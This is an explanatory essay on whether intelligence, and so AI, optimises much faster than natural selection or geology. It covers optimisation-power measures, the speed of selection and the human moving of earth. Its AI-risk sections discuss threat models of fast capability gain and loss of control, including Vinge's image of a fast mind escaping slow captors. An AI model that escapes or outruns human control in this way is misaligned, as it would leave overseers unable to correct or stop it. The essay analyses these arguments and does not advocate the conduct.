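# Intelligence as a fast optimising process compared with evolution and geology

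## The claim that intelligence outpaces nature

People make new things much faster than nature does. Mountain ranges take tens of millions of years to rise and complex organs take hundreds of thousands of years or longer to evolve, while engineers can build a new kind of machine in a few years and a programmer can write a useful program in an afternoon. Several writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) treat this difference as evidence about the future. They reason that intelligence gave humans their speed, and that a machine with more intelligence, or with the same intelligence running faster, might outpace people by as much as people outpace evolution. Events might then move too quickly for anyone to steer.

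### Mountains, organs and machines

The Himalayas began to rise between 40 and 50 million years ago, according to the US Geological Survey's *The Himalayas*, and they still gain more than a centimetre a year. They rise because of plate tectonics. PBS explains that slow convection in the hot rock beneath Earth's outer shell moves the plates that make up the shell, along with the continents on top. India drifted north at about nine metres a century until it ran into Eurasia. The continental rock on both sides has about the same density, so neither plate could sink, and the crust buckled and thickened, to as much as 78 kilometres under Tibet according to the American Museum of Natural History's *Formation of the Himalayas*. The uplift may have begun earlier, since Live Science's *A single massive tectonic collision?* covers newer work that dates its start to 61 to 63 million years ago, before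 the continents met. A difference of twenty million years hardly affects a comparison with human building.

Living things change by natural selection. Individuals of a species differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and variants that help their bearers leave more offspring become more common over the generations. New variants arise by mutation, regardless of what the animal needs. *Reconsidering the goals of evolution education* (2022) rightly notes that although this variation arises by chance, chance does not determine the outcome. *The genome of the live-bearing fish Heterandria formosa* (2019) recounts Darwin's explanation that complex organs started simple and gradually became complex. In *The evolution of eyes and visually guided behaviour*, Nilsson (2009) lists four innovations in the evolution of the eye, in order: efficient light-sensitive pigments, a dark screen that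 let the animal tell where light was coming from, folded membranes in the light-sensing cells, and focusing optics.

Organs rarely fossilise, so their origins are hard to date. The Poeciliidae, a family of small live-bearing fish, are an unusually good case because placentas evolved in the family at least nine separate times, and some species with a placenta have close relatives without one. *Heterochronic changes in gene expression underlie placental evolution* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compares two such pairs. In the species without a placenta, the mother stocks the egg with yolk before fertilisation, and the embryo loses weight as it develops. In *Poeciliopsis prolifica*, which has a placenta, the tissue around the egg keeps feeding the embryo, and the newborn has eight times the dry mass of the fertilised egg. That species and its nearest relative without a placenta shared an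 ancestor 0.75 million years ago, and the other pair shared one 2.36 million years ago. If those ancestors had no placenta, as Li, Campbell and colleagues infer, the organ took at most that long to appear in each pair.

On the human side, shipbuilders in London began the *Great Eastern*, an iron steamship far larger than any before it, in 1854 and launched it in 1858. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a faster example in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008), writing that a programmer can design a complex machine with a hundred interdependent elements in a single afternoon.

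The shipbuilders and the programmer both drew on cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that each generation inherits by learning and adds to. A cat also learns, Yudkowsky noted, but what it has learned is lost when it dies. Michael Muthukrishna, who studies cultural evolution, pointed out on the podcast Clearer Thinking that genes are only one way for an animal to work out how to survive in a new environment. Humans rely unusually heavily on learning from others. In *What Is Man That Thou Art Mindful*, the economist Brad DeLong summarises the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view, which attributes this to slow maturation rather than to people being much cleverer than other apes. A brain that stays plastic for longer can take in a great deal of other people's know-how.

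A popular way to picture these spans is to compress Earth's history into 24 hours. On that scale, our species evolved in the last four seconds. The Himalayas have been rising for about a quarter of an hour, *Poeciliopsis prolifica* split from its relative about fourteen seconds ago, and the 250 years since James Watt's steam engine take up about five thousandths of a second.

### How writers came to use the comparison

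The contrast is older than computers. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper. He compared the simple lever with the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern* and marvelled at the "gigantic strides" machinery had made while animals and plants progressed slowly. He also thought that usefulness to people had done for machines what natural selection had done for living things. His remedy was to destroy every machine immediately, though it is hard to tell how seriously he meant it. In his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a fictional author says that he fears no existing machine, only the "extraordinary rapidity" with which machines are turning into something else.

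Alan Turing (1950) applied the comparison to AI when he proposed building a simple "child machine", teaching it, and then trying altered versions, with the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection. He expected this to be faster than evolution because he considered survival of the fittest "a slow method for measuring advantages", and because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause does not have to wait for a chance mutation to fix it.

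The best-known statement of this claim came from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) says that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection can work, because "the world acts as its own simulator". For example, natural selection can test thicker fur only through animals living or dying in real winters, while a person can imagine the winter and sew a coat. Vinge estimated that humans, by running such "what-if's" in their heads, solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. Later arguments depend on his next claim, that machines running the same simulations at much higher speed would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or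 after 2030.

Yudkowsky developed the idea in 2008 in a series of blog essays, written as one side of a debate with the economist Robin Hanson and collected in a 2013 book by Hanson and Yudkowsky. *The First World Takeover* begins with a universe in which nothing built on anything else. A star that burned longer than its neighbours did not pass the trait on. This changed with the first molecule that copied itself with occasional errors, because better copiers became more common and produced variants of their own. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* extends the account to humans. In it, Yudkowsky classed natural selection and human intelligence together as optimising processes, which reliably reach a few high-ranking outcomes from many starting points, and argued that selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new design. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* he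 wrote that selection's slowness was fitting for the first such process, and in *Surprised by Brains* he presented the dispute as a dialogue between a believer in brains and a sceptic. He cautioned that such analogies are at best good for qualitative predictions.

Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran Yudkowsky's institute, retold the history as a story in *Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter of an online book. Two disembodied spirits watch the universe for nine billion years, and almost nothing happens. Then a molecule in a pool of water copies itself. One spirit wonders whether this will lead to squirrels. The other finds the idea absurd, because at the pace so far, a squirrel would not appear by chance until long after the universe had run down. But some of the copies contain errors, a few of the errors copy better, and a few billion years later there are animals with brains. One line of apes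 seems unremarkable, and a sensible spirit might guess that its larger brain would speed things up by half. Instead, the apes domesticate crops, record debts in writing, specialise, and develop science and space travel.

The story is a warning about extrapolation. The spirits twice base their predictions on a very long record, and both times they are wrong because a new kind of search has started. Muehlhauser expects this to happen a third time, when machines come to understand and rewrite their own methods of thinking. People would then be onlookers, as the chimpanzees were.

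These writers differ widely on how much faster intelligence is than evolution. Vinge's "thousands of times" is three or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Yudkowsky's comparison of an afternoon with millions of years implies nine or more. Muehlhauser wrote that a programmer can make innovations in a day that evolution could not have found in billions of years, which would imply at least eleven. As worded, though, his claim is about what evolution can find at all, and only loosely about speed. None of them compared the two processes on the same task.

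The argument is no longer pure speculation, and people still make it. In 2025, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers, the book's central claim is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

### The argument in five premises

No single text lays the reasoning out in full. Put together from these sources, it runs as follows.

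1. Natural selection and intelligence do the same kind of work: both find rare, well-functioning designs among an enormous number of possible ones.
2. Intelligence does this work faster than selection, by orders of magnitude.
3. The gap comes from how intelligence searches. It can test a design in imagination, and it can pass on what it learns without waiting for births and deaths.
4. AI can have those features to a greater degree than people do, and it can also improve itself.
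5. Fast design becomes fast change in the world.

The conclusion is that AI could bring a rapid capability gain, meaning that AI systems would become more capable too quickly for people and institutions to respond.

Premise 1 makes the comparison meaningful. The speeds of selection and thought are worth comparing only if both are ways of arriving at good designs. A cheetah is faster than a glacier, but nothing about AI follows from that. Yudkowsky granted that treating selection and thought this way is an approximation, since neither evolution nor human beings have fully consistent preferences. Premise 1 does not cover mountains. They illustrate a different point from the fish, which is how slowly the physical world can change when nothing is searching for anything.

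Premise 3 connects the human record to what computers might do. If humans overtook natural selection because of the way they search, a computer might search that way too, and premise 4 says that it can do so better. The human record would tell us little about computers if the cause had instead been human hands or a run of mild climate. The second half of premise 4 adds that an AI might alter the part of itself that does the thinking, which has no clear precedent in humans. People have improved their tools and methods, but their brains are much like those of the first farmers. Vinge quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design better machines than itself, since designing machines is one of those activities, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

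Premise 5 connects designing something to building it. Without that premise, an AI might produce a thousand years' worth of blueprints in a week and barely change the physical world.

Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart explain in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024) why speed alone might be dangerous. Controlling events takes time, because people must notice problems while they are small, understand them, and choose a response. Grace, Young and Hart compare this to stopping a car, where perfect brakes do not help a driver who has had no time to react. Whether events move too quickly therefore depends on the speed of the response, and one of the counterarguments they list is that AI would probably also speed up the detection of risks and the response to them.

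### Three meanings of "fast"

Near the end of *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky describes an AI that thinks at the speed of transistors, invents self-replicating molecular factories and improves its own source code. These three fears often appear together, but each depends on different premises, so a reader can reject one and keep the others.

One fear is that AI will improve quickly, so that this year's system is far more capable than last year's and next month's is more capable again. This fear depends mainly on the second half of premise 4. Premises 1 to 3 support it indirectly, as evidence that a better way of searching can open a very large lead. Premise 5 is not needed for the improvement, at least if it comes from better software, but it is needed before the new capability changes much outside the computers.

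Another fear is of AI that acts quickly, even if it never improves itself. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, which would be seconds or minutes for the masters, the prisoner would surely find a way out. This fear requires only that thinking can run much faster than it does in people, which is the part of premises 2 and 4 that concerns raw speed. It does not depend on whether selection and thought are the same kind of process. Premise 5 matters only when the action is physical, since moving money or breaking into a network happens at the speed of software. Vinge thought a mind that was only faster was the weaker kind of superhuman mind. He suggested that a dog's mind running very fast might live through a thousand years without reaching a human insight.

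The remaining fear is that factories, robots, power stations and weapons will multiply faster than governments can regulate them or rivals can match them. Yudkowsky's molecular factories are the extreme version, since machines that build copies of themselves multiply by doubling. The fear depends almost entirely on premise 5. It also depends on the first half of premise 4, because an AI must be good enough to design and run such an industry, but that AI's abilities could have stopped rising years earlier.

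## What makes a process an optimiser, and why geology is not one

Premise 1 classes natural selection and intelligence together as processes that find rare, well-functioning designs. If the processes that form rivers and mountain ranges belong in that class too, then nearly everything is an optimiser, and we can learn little about AI from the likeness between selection and thought. Writers on AI risk have proposed two main tests for an optimiser. One is how rare the result is, and the other is whether the system recovers when something disturbs it.

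### Counting in bits

Yudkowsky describes an optimising process as one that hits a small target in a large search space, the set of all designs or outcomes it could in principle produce. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of a car whose parts are jumbled at random. The result would almost certainly not roll.

His essay *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) puts a number on this. The calculation needs a ranking of outcomes from worst to best and a way of counting them. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, divide by the number of all possible outcomes, and take minus the base-two logarithm:

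optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

Optimisation power is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), getting the second-best of eight outcomes is worth 2 bits, because it is in the top quarter. *How to measure optimisation power* gives a figure of 19.9 bits for a one-in-a-million result.

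Ten books can stand on a shelf in 3,628,800 different orders. Suppose their owner wants them in alphabetical order and judges any arrangement by how many pairs of books are the wrong way round. Only one order is perfect, so reaching it scores 21.8 bits. If two neighbouring books end up swapped, eight other orders are just as good and one is better, so the target grows to 10 orders and the score drops to 18.5 bits.

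The score is the same whether the owner sorts the books in a minute or shuffles them blindly until they happen to be in alphabetical order. At one shuffle every ten seconds, day and night, shuffling would take more than a year on average. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay complained that the formula has no term for the number of trials, and another later distinguished "power", which an outsider can see in the result, from "effort", which depends on how the search works. The formula also leaves out energy, although Yudkowsky notes that forcing a single switch into a chosen position must release some waste heat.

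Measuring optimisation in bits leaves a serious gap in an argument about speed, because bits measure how rare a design is but not how long a process took to reach it. To show that thought is faster than selection, we would have to give both the same target and time them.

The score also depends on the ranking. If the owner wanted the books shelved from Z to A, the alphabetical shelf would score zero bits, since every possible order is at least as good. Any result also comes top of some ranking. Thirty coin flips produce a string with odds of about one in a billion, and it is always possible to pretend that a mind wanted that exact string. Yudkowsky's answer is that we should attribute goals to a process only when doing so makes predictions shorter. If stating a process's goal does not help anyone foresee what it will do next, or if a simpler description does as well, there is no reason to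 call it an optimiser. For example, there is no reason to say that a coin that always lands heads wants to do so, because "it always lands heads" already describes its behaviour completely.

The harder problem is choosing the baseline, the spread of outcomes to expect without optimisation. Treating every order of the books as equally likely makes sense for a shuffled pile. If the books come out of a removal firm's boxes, and half the time they are still in order, the same tidy shelf counts as only one bit of optimisation. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and argued that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem, basically". That seems right for real designs, since nobody knows what fraction of possible fish have a working placenta, or which set of possible fish to count. Yudkowsky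 concedes that exact figures can't be obtained for the vast majority of real problems. The formula makes the idea of optimisation precise, but nobody has used it to compare evolution with engineering.

### Coming back after a disturbance

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimisation by how a system behaves over time rather than by a count of probabilities. An optimising system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, which Flint calls the basin of attraction, and it keeps doing so even if it is disturbed along the way.

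Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by starting with a guess and correcting it in small steps. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still ends at 1.414, whereas most software would crash or print a wrong answer. A crew building a house also recovers from interference. If someone pulls down a wall overnight, the builders put it up again the next day. Billiard balls in motion do not recover, since nudging one ball changes where they all come to rest. Neither does a satellite, which stays in whatever new orbit a push puts it in. Daniel Filan had proposed the bottle cap as a problem case for definitions of this kind, because a cap keeps water in a small region and so might count as an optimiser. Under Flint's definition it does not, because water that gets outside the bottle has no tendency to return.

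Flint treats optimising as a matter of degree. A ball rolling into a valley is a weak optimiser, because a fence across the slope can stop it. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the fence. The robot also has what Flint calls retargetability, because changing one sign in its code might make it carry the ball to the top of the hill instead. No microscopic change to the valley would make the ball roll somewhere else. A tree is in between, because it can sprout a new trunk if it is cut off at the base, but changing the shape of its leaves would mean altering the genes in all its cells at once.

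Flint acknowledges that his definition is very close to what mathematicians call an attractor, a state that a changing system settles into. The definition is therefore broad enough to include a draining bathtub and many other processes that nobody would call design.

### Rivers, crystals and reefs

Rain reaches the sea from almost anywhere in a river's catchment. If a landslide blocks the valley, a lake rises behind it until the water spills over. A river therefore passes Flint's test better than the ball does. Its score in bits depends on the baseline. The score is high if the baseline is water scattered at random over the land, because sea level is then a small target, but it is about zero if the baseline is water flowing under gravity, which reaches the sea by default. Yudkowsky's coin example shows that gravity is the right baseline, since "water runs downhill" predicts the outcome without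 mentioning goals.

One commenter on his essay objected that, by the same reasoning, draughts must take no optimising, since a program had recently played provably perfect draughts and its moves are as determined as water running downhill. The commenter had a fair point that a process does not stop being an optimiser once someone understands it. But someone had to find that program among all the programs that play draughts badly, which is not true of a river's path downhill.

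A bit count can greatly overstate optimisation if its baseline leaves out relevant physics. A grain of table salt contains roughly 10¹⁸ ions, with sodium and chloride in strict alternation. Measured against a random arrangement of the same ions on the same sites, that pattern is worth about 10¹⁸ bits. The human genome holds at most about six billion, at two bits a letter, so drying seawater would absurdly appear to outperform evolution more than a hundred million times over. This happens because the baseline ignores electrical attraction, which makes a salt crystal the expected result when brine dries. The crystal also passes Flint's test, since a chipped one in strong brine can grow its corner back.

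The natural nuclear reactor at Oklo in Gabon looks more like a machine. About two billion years ago, groundwater seeped into a rich seam of uranium ore there and slowed the neutrons enough to sustain a chain reaction. The heat drove the water off, the reaction died down, the rock cooled, and the water came back, in a cycle that repeated for hundreds of thousands of years. By Flint's test, the reactor was a decent thermostat. It was also extremely rare, since geologists know of no natural reactor outside that part of Gabon. But this rarity was luck. A few of the world's thousands of uranium deposits happened to have the right richness, size and water supply, and nothing pushed the others towards those conditions. A rare result is evidence of optimising only when a process reaches it reliably from many starting points.

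A beaver dam passes both tests, even when the baseline includes physical processes. Floods sometimes pile logs into a jam, but they do not build a sealed wall in one stream after another, and beavers repair breaches. The beaver's search for a leak and the sticks to plug it takes a few nights, while the search by natural selection that produced dam-building took many generations. Yudkowsky points out that beavers cannot work out how to build hives, nor bees how to build dams.

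Coral reefs are the hardest case for separating life from geology. The Great Barrier Reef is more than 2,000 kilometres long and consists mostly of limestone, but small animals secreted much of it. Selection shaped the animals, their skeletons, and their partnership with the algae that help feed them. The reef as a whole can grow upwards as the sea rises and regrow after a storm, so it passes Flint's test. But reefs do not leave offspring that inherit a successful shape, so selection never worked on the reef's shape as it did on the coral.

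The placenta, the beaver's instinct and the steamship all have a history of variants, some of which lasted because they did a job better than others. The river and the salt crystal have no such history. Neither definition mentions it, but premise 1 holds up fairly well once it is added. The placenta evolved separately nine times in one family of fish, which is about as close as nature comes to running the same search from different starting points. Evolution still differs from engineering, because selection ranks variants only by how well they spread. Yudkowsky notes that a gene pool can evolve its way to extinction, which an engineer would not count as success.

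### What mountains can stand for

A mountain range has a weak tendency to regain its height. As erosion strips rock from the top, the lightened crust floats higher on the hot rock beneath, as a ship rises when it is unloaded. That puts the Himalayas in the same class as the ball in the valley. But no range inherits anything from an earlier one, and no fold in the rock survived because it did a job better than other folds. Plate tectonics performs no design task, even slowly, so it is meaningless to say that engineers design ten million times faster than tectonics does, whereas the same claim about natural selection could be true or false.

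Geology does give a sense of scale, in size as well as time. The Indian plate, for example, weighs roughly four billion billion tonnes. This sense of scale is useful background for premise 5, on turning designs into physical change, but it adds nothing to premises 2 and 3.

Even as a comparison of speed, the comparison with geology is selective, because it relies on mountain-building, one of the slowest natural processes. In May 1980, about 2.5 cubic kilometres of rock slid off the north side of Mount St Helens within minutes. The 2011 earthquake off Japan shifted part of the country's main island by more than two metres. Neither event was directed at a goal, so speed, like size, is not a sign of intelligence.

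People also cause large effects that nobody aimed at. Engineers build large dams to create reservoirs, but The Conversation's *Our effect on the earth is real* describes how filling them commonly sets off earthquakes, including one of magnitude five at the Thomson Dam in Victoria, Australia, and one of magnitude six in India.

### Earth moved and things made

Several researchers have compared human and natural effects on the same scale. In *On the history of humans as geomorphic agents*, the geologist Roger Hooke (2000) estimated how much soil and rock people have moved over the past few thousand years. For past societies with datable remains, he divided the mass they moved by the population and the number of years. At the Maya city of Copán, for instance, about 20,000 people moved 5.3 million tonnes of material over some 400 years, or 665 kilograms per person per year. Where the remains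 didn't account for roads or mining, he multiplied the result by 1.2 or 1.5. For his own time, he estimated about 30 tonnes per person per year in the United States and 6 tonnes worldwide.

Those figures cover only what people moved on purpose. Hooke counted farmland erosion separately, and estimated it at about 35 tonnes a year from each hectare of cropland in the developing world and 10 from each hectare of pasture. Feeding each person takes 0.3 hectares of crops and 0.6 of pasture, so erosion comes to more than 16 tonnes per person a year. That is well above the intentional total, although most of this soil travels only a short way. Hooke calculated that everything people had moved in 5,000 years would make a mountain range 4,000 metres high, 40 kilometres wide and 100 kilometres long, about a twenty-fourth of the length of the Himalayas.

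Wilkinson (2004), in *Humans as Geologic Agents*, used the amount of sedimentary rock laid down over the last half billion years to estimate that natural erosion lowers the continents by a few tens of metres per million years. Ball (2005), in *The earth moves most for humans*, puts the current rate from farming and construction at about 360 metres per million years, enough to remove the volume of the Grand Canyon in fifty years. Accounts of Wilkinson's work differ. Live Science's *Earth Movers* gives the human rate as ten times the natural one, with a natural rate of 60 feet (18 metres) per million years, but 360 metres is twenty times that. It also has people overtaking nature early in the first millennium, while Ball has them drawing level only about 1,000 years ago. The comparison is also uneven, because it sets a modern rate against an average over half a billion years, which hides any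 centuries of fast erosion.

*Humans are the most significant global geomorphological driving force* (Cooper, Brown and colleagues, 2018) gives the largest estimate of how much material people move. The estimate starts from mining and cement statistics and adds waste rock from mining, sand and gravel for building, construction earthworks, and dredging. The total for 2015 was 316 billion tonnes, or about 150 cubic kilometres. The world's major rivers carry 12.8 billion tonnes of sediment to the sea each year, about one twenty-fifth as much, and people have moved more than the rivers since around 1955. In 2015, people took about six days to move as much rock as slid off Mount St Helens.

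Much of the 316 billion tonnes comes from one rough multiplier. There are no global statistics for construction earthworks, so Cooper and colleagues assumed that builders dig up twice the weight of the cement, sand and gravel they use. By subtraction, this item comes to some 135 billion tonnes, over two-fifths of the total. Their sample of real projects gave ratios of 1.7 for buildings and dams, 2.1 for railways and 21.5 for roads, so the true figure may well be higher. The total also excludes farm erosion. The paper's title is slightly overstated. Moving soil across a building site differs from carrying silt to the ocean, as a river does, and people move more material than geological processes only at the surface, since they do not move continents.

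Later work supports this. Cendrero and colleagues (2022) describe a "great geomorphic acceleration" since the mid-twentieth century. In their research on metal mining and rivers, Macklin and colleagues cite an estimate that solid mine waste alone now makes up a third of the Earth's sediment budget.

Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020), in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, compared the mass of human-made objects still in use with the dry mass of all living things. Human-made mass was 3 per cent of living mass in 1900. It then doubled about every twenty years and matched living mass, at roughly 1.1 trillion tonnes, in 2020, give or take six years. Buildings and infrastructure now outweigh trees and shrubs, and plastic weighs twice as much as all animals. People were adding about 30 billion tonnes a year, so if that rate has held, the total is now approaching 1.3 trillion.

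The date when human-made mass overtakes living mass depends on what is counted. It is 2013 if demolished and discarded objects are included, and 2037 if the water in living things is included. Elhacham and colleagues also tried adding earthworks, dredging and mine waste, largely using data from Cooper and colleagues, which moved the date back to 1975. The crossover is also partly due to people roughly halving the mass of the world's plants since farming began.

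### Intelligence, energy or numbers

These figures are an imperfect measure of what intelligence can do, because they also reflect population growth. According to totals from Cooper and colleagues, people moved about 150 billion tonnes between 1925 and 1949, or 6 billion a year, and about 3,700 billion between 2000 and 2015, or some 230 billion a year. The yearly amount rose nearly fortyfold while world population roughly tripled between the middles of the two periods, so the amount moved per person rose about twelvefold. Hooke told Ball that population growth was most of the problem. That may be true of farmland, where better methods have reduced the soil lost per person, but it is not true of digging.

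People in 2015 had bigger excavators and much more fuel than their grandparents, but they were not twelve times as clever. Humanity uses about 18 trillion watts, according to *The Anthropocene by the Numbers* (2021), or about 2,300 watts per person, which is more than twenty times the power of a human body.

Some of the extra digging reflects a harder task rather than better design. Miners have used up the richer deposits, so a four-gram gold ring now takes between 1 and 4 tonnes of ore, compared with 0.3 tonnes in 1925. The weight of what people have made is an equally poor guide to design, since most of it is concrete, sand and gravel, and a tonne of gravel counts for as much as a tonne of computer chips.

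Still, the fuel did nothing to the landscape until people worked out how to use it. Coal lay in the ground for some 300 million years before anyone built a steam shovel. The figures are therefore good evidence that a species that searches by thought can reshape a planet's surface. Earth-moving grew by about 4 per cent a year between 2010 and 2015, a rate that would double it in about seventeen years. That is extremely fast compared with the formation of the Himalayas, but slow compared with the changes a programmer can make to software in an afternoon.

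In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Hanson asked how optimisation power differs from wealth and power, which also let people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky answered that bits of optimisation alone are not enough to measure intelligence. He defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so results count for more when they use fewer resources and span many different fields. A country that buys twice as many excavators can move twice as much earth without being more intelligent.

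## How fast natural selection works

Premise 2 is that intelligence finds good designs orders of magnitude faster than natural selection does. Biologists have been estimating the speed of natural selection for about a century, and their results depend heavily on whether they count years or generations.

### How long a useful variant takes to spread

Suppose one animal in a population of 100,000 is born with a mutation that gives its carriers 3 per cent more surviving offspring than their neighbours. Geneticists write this advantage as s = 0.03. The mutation will probably still disappear, because its first carrier may be eaten young or happen not to pass it on. The chance that it spreads to the whole population, which is called fixation, is about 2s, or 6 per cent.

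The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane derived that figure in 1927. He treated each copy of a gene as leaving a random number of copies in the next generation, 1 + s on average. A line of copies dies out only if the lines from every copy in the next generation die out too. If π is the chance of lasting survival, this gives 1 − π = e^(−(1 + s)π). When s is small, the solution is close to 2s.

Once a hundred or so copies exist, luck matters much less. If p is the fraction of the population with the variant, p rises each generation by about s × p × (1 − p), the equation that *Selection As Noisy Channel* uses. The rise is slow at first, when there are few carriers, and slow again at the end, when there are few non-carriers left to replace. Adding up the generations from one carrier to all but one gives

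generations to fixation ≈ 2 ln(N) ÷ s

where N is the size of the population and ln is the natural logarithm. With the numbers above, that is about 768 generations. For an animal that breeds at 25, it takes some 19,000 years. For bacteria that divide every 20 minutes, it takes less than 11 days. The two cases differ by a factor of about 650,000, and all of it comes from generation time.

Population size has little effect, since a population a thousand times larger would need only 1,228 generations. The size of the advantage matters far more. A variant with an advantage of 0.3 per cent takes ten times as long to spread and is a tenth as likely to survive its early generations.

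The formula leaves out the wait for a successful mutation to appear. Mammals miscopy any given letter of their DNA about once in every 100 million times it is copied. Among 100,000 animals with two copies of each gene, a change to one particular letter turns up about once in 500 generations, and only one in 17 of those changes spreads. The average wait is therefore more than 8,000 generations, over ten times as long as the spread. The wait is much shorter if any of a hundred different mutations would help, and there is no wait if a few animals already carry the variant.

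Even an eye might evolve quickly. In 1994 Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger modelled a flat patch of light-sensitive tissue turning into an eye with a focusing lens. They counted 1,829 steps, each a 1 per cent change in some length, angle or density. They assumed selection so weak that a trait changed by only 0.005 per cent per generation, and calculated that the eye would take about 364,000 generations to evolve, or less than 400,000 years for small sea creatures that breed once a year. They left out the nerves and brain that an eye needs, and assumed that useful variation never runs out.

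### Paying for evolution in deaths

An animal has thousands of genes, so the overall speed of evolution depends on how many variants can spread at once. Haldane argued in 1957 that only a few can, because selection works through deaths and a population can withstand only a limited number of them.

*Substitution load revisited* (2025) retraces his reasoning. In each generation, animals without the better variant die in slightly greater numbers than they would have with it. Haldane called the extra deaths selective, and counted offspring never born as well. They number s × (1 − p) × N per generation. Adding them up until the variant is fixed gives

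total selective deaths ≈ N × ln(1 ÷ p₀)

where p₀ is the fraction that carried the variant at the start. The advantage s has cancelled out, because strong selection kills more animals in each generation but finishes sooner. If one animal in 10,000 carried the variant at first, the deaths add up to about nine times the population.

Haldane estimated that replacing one gene typically requires selective deaths equal to 30 times the population, after allowing for complications such as variants that have no effect unless an animal inherits two copies. He then supposed that selective deaths in each generation might equal a tenth of the population, which would allow one replacement every 300 generations. The human line split from that of the chimpanzees perhaps six million years ago, so by these figures it has had time for about 800 replacements.

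Biologists have disputed nearly every step of Haldane's argument. One death can remove several inferior variants at once, so the same deaths can contribute to several replacements. Frozen Evolution's *Haldane's dilemma applies only to hard selection* adds that the limit applies only if an organism's survival depends on its own quality, however good its rivals are. An oak drops thousands of acorns on ground that has room for one new tree. Nearly all of them would die anyway, so there are no extra deaths if the best one gets the space.

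Felsenstein argued that the cost of selection comes from a worsening environment, which makes the old variant a liability. A favourable mutation that spreads while conditions stay the same has no such cost, and even leaves the population better able to bear later costs. If the environment changes too fast, the population goes extinct rather than evolving slowly. Haldane's figure of one-tenth for selective deaths was also largely a guess. *Substitution load revisited* concludes that a high proportion of deaths can be selective, and if selective deaths equalled half the population in each generation, the 300 generations would fall to 60.

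A firmer limit arises because genes are carried together on chromosomes. Two good mutations that arise in different animals at nearby points on the same chromosome compete, because no descendant can inherit both until a chromosome breaks and rejoins between them. Weissman and Barton (2012), in *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*, calculated that this interference limits replacements to one per centimorgan every 200 generations. A centimorgan is a length of chromosome whose ends are separated by such a break in about 1 per cent of eggs or sperm. The human genome is roughly 3,500 centimorgans long, so the limit is about 17 replacements per generation, some 5,000 times Haldane's rate.

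### Bits per generation

Optimisation power in bits leaves out time, but bits per generation would measure speed. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, defined genetic information as minus the logarithm of the probability of getting it by chance, which is essentially Yudkowsky's optimisation power. A variant that starts in one animal out of 1,024 and spreads to all of them adds 10 bits. Kimura showed that the rate of gain is proportional to Haldane's cost of selection per generation. His estimate of that cost gives about 0.29 bits per generation, or of the order of 100 million bits (about 12 megabytes) over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period.

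In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends a limit he first published in 1995 on how fast a population can gain information through natural selection. He counts only information that appears in an animal's body or behaviour. For example, a population gains one bit if it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed over many generations. If each pair has n offspring and two survive on average, the limit for all traits combined is log₂(n ÷ 2) bits per generation. That is one bit for four offspring and three bits for sixteen.

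Worden illustrates this with a new sense organ that needs 40 bits and raises fitness by 20 per cent. Random variation would produce all 40 bits together in about one animal in a trillion, so he splits the organ into ten stages of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2 per cent. One animal in 16 has the first stage by chance, and the stage spreads to half the population in about 130 generations. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation, not counting any wait for mutations.

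Worden also applies the limit to brains. If brain design gained a tenth of a bit in each of 100 million generations, the most complex animal brain would contain about 10 million bits of design. He concludes that human brains can differ in design from those of other primates by at most a few per cent, and that most of the difference is size. His own figures imply a much smaller difference, since two million years contain about 80,000 human generations, which at a tenth of a bit each would add 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte.

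The physicist David MacKay had reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, a genome is a string of G switches, each set to good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in every generation and the less fit half dies. The fitness of random genomes typically differs by on the order of √G, so removing the worse half raises the average by roughly that much. Without sex, the survivors soon resemble one another and progress slows to about one bit per generation. With sex, each child gets a new mixture of its parents' switches, which restores the differences that selection acts on. For a genome of 100 million bits, that allows up to about 10,000 bits per generation.

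Worden considers MacKay's additive fitness absurd, because changing one letter in a gene can stop a protein folding and changing one part of an eye can make it useless. He also says that fitness is at the very least a product of many contributions, since a chain of chemical reactions needs every one of its enzymes. But MacKay's model uses fitness only to rank individuals, and the ranking stays the same if each good switch multiplies fitness by a fixed factor instead of adding to it. The objection therefore works only where one bad part brings the whole product to zero. Some traits are like that, but others, such as human height, depend on thousands of variants with small effects that roughly add up.

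Worden also says he can think of no way for sex to shorten the 1,300 generations. He may be right about a single organ, but his limit is on the total for all traits, and sex allows a population to improve hundreds of traits at the same time.

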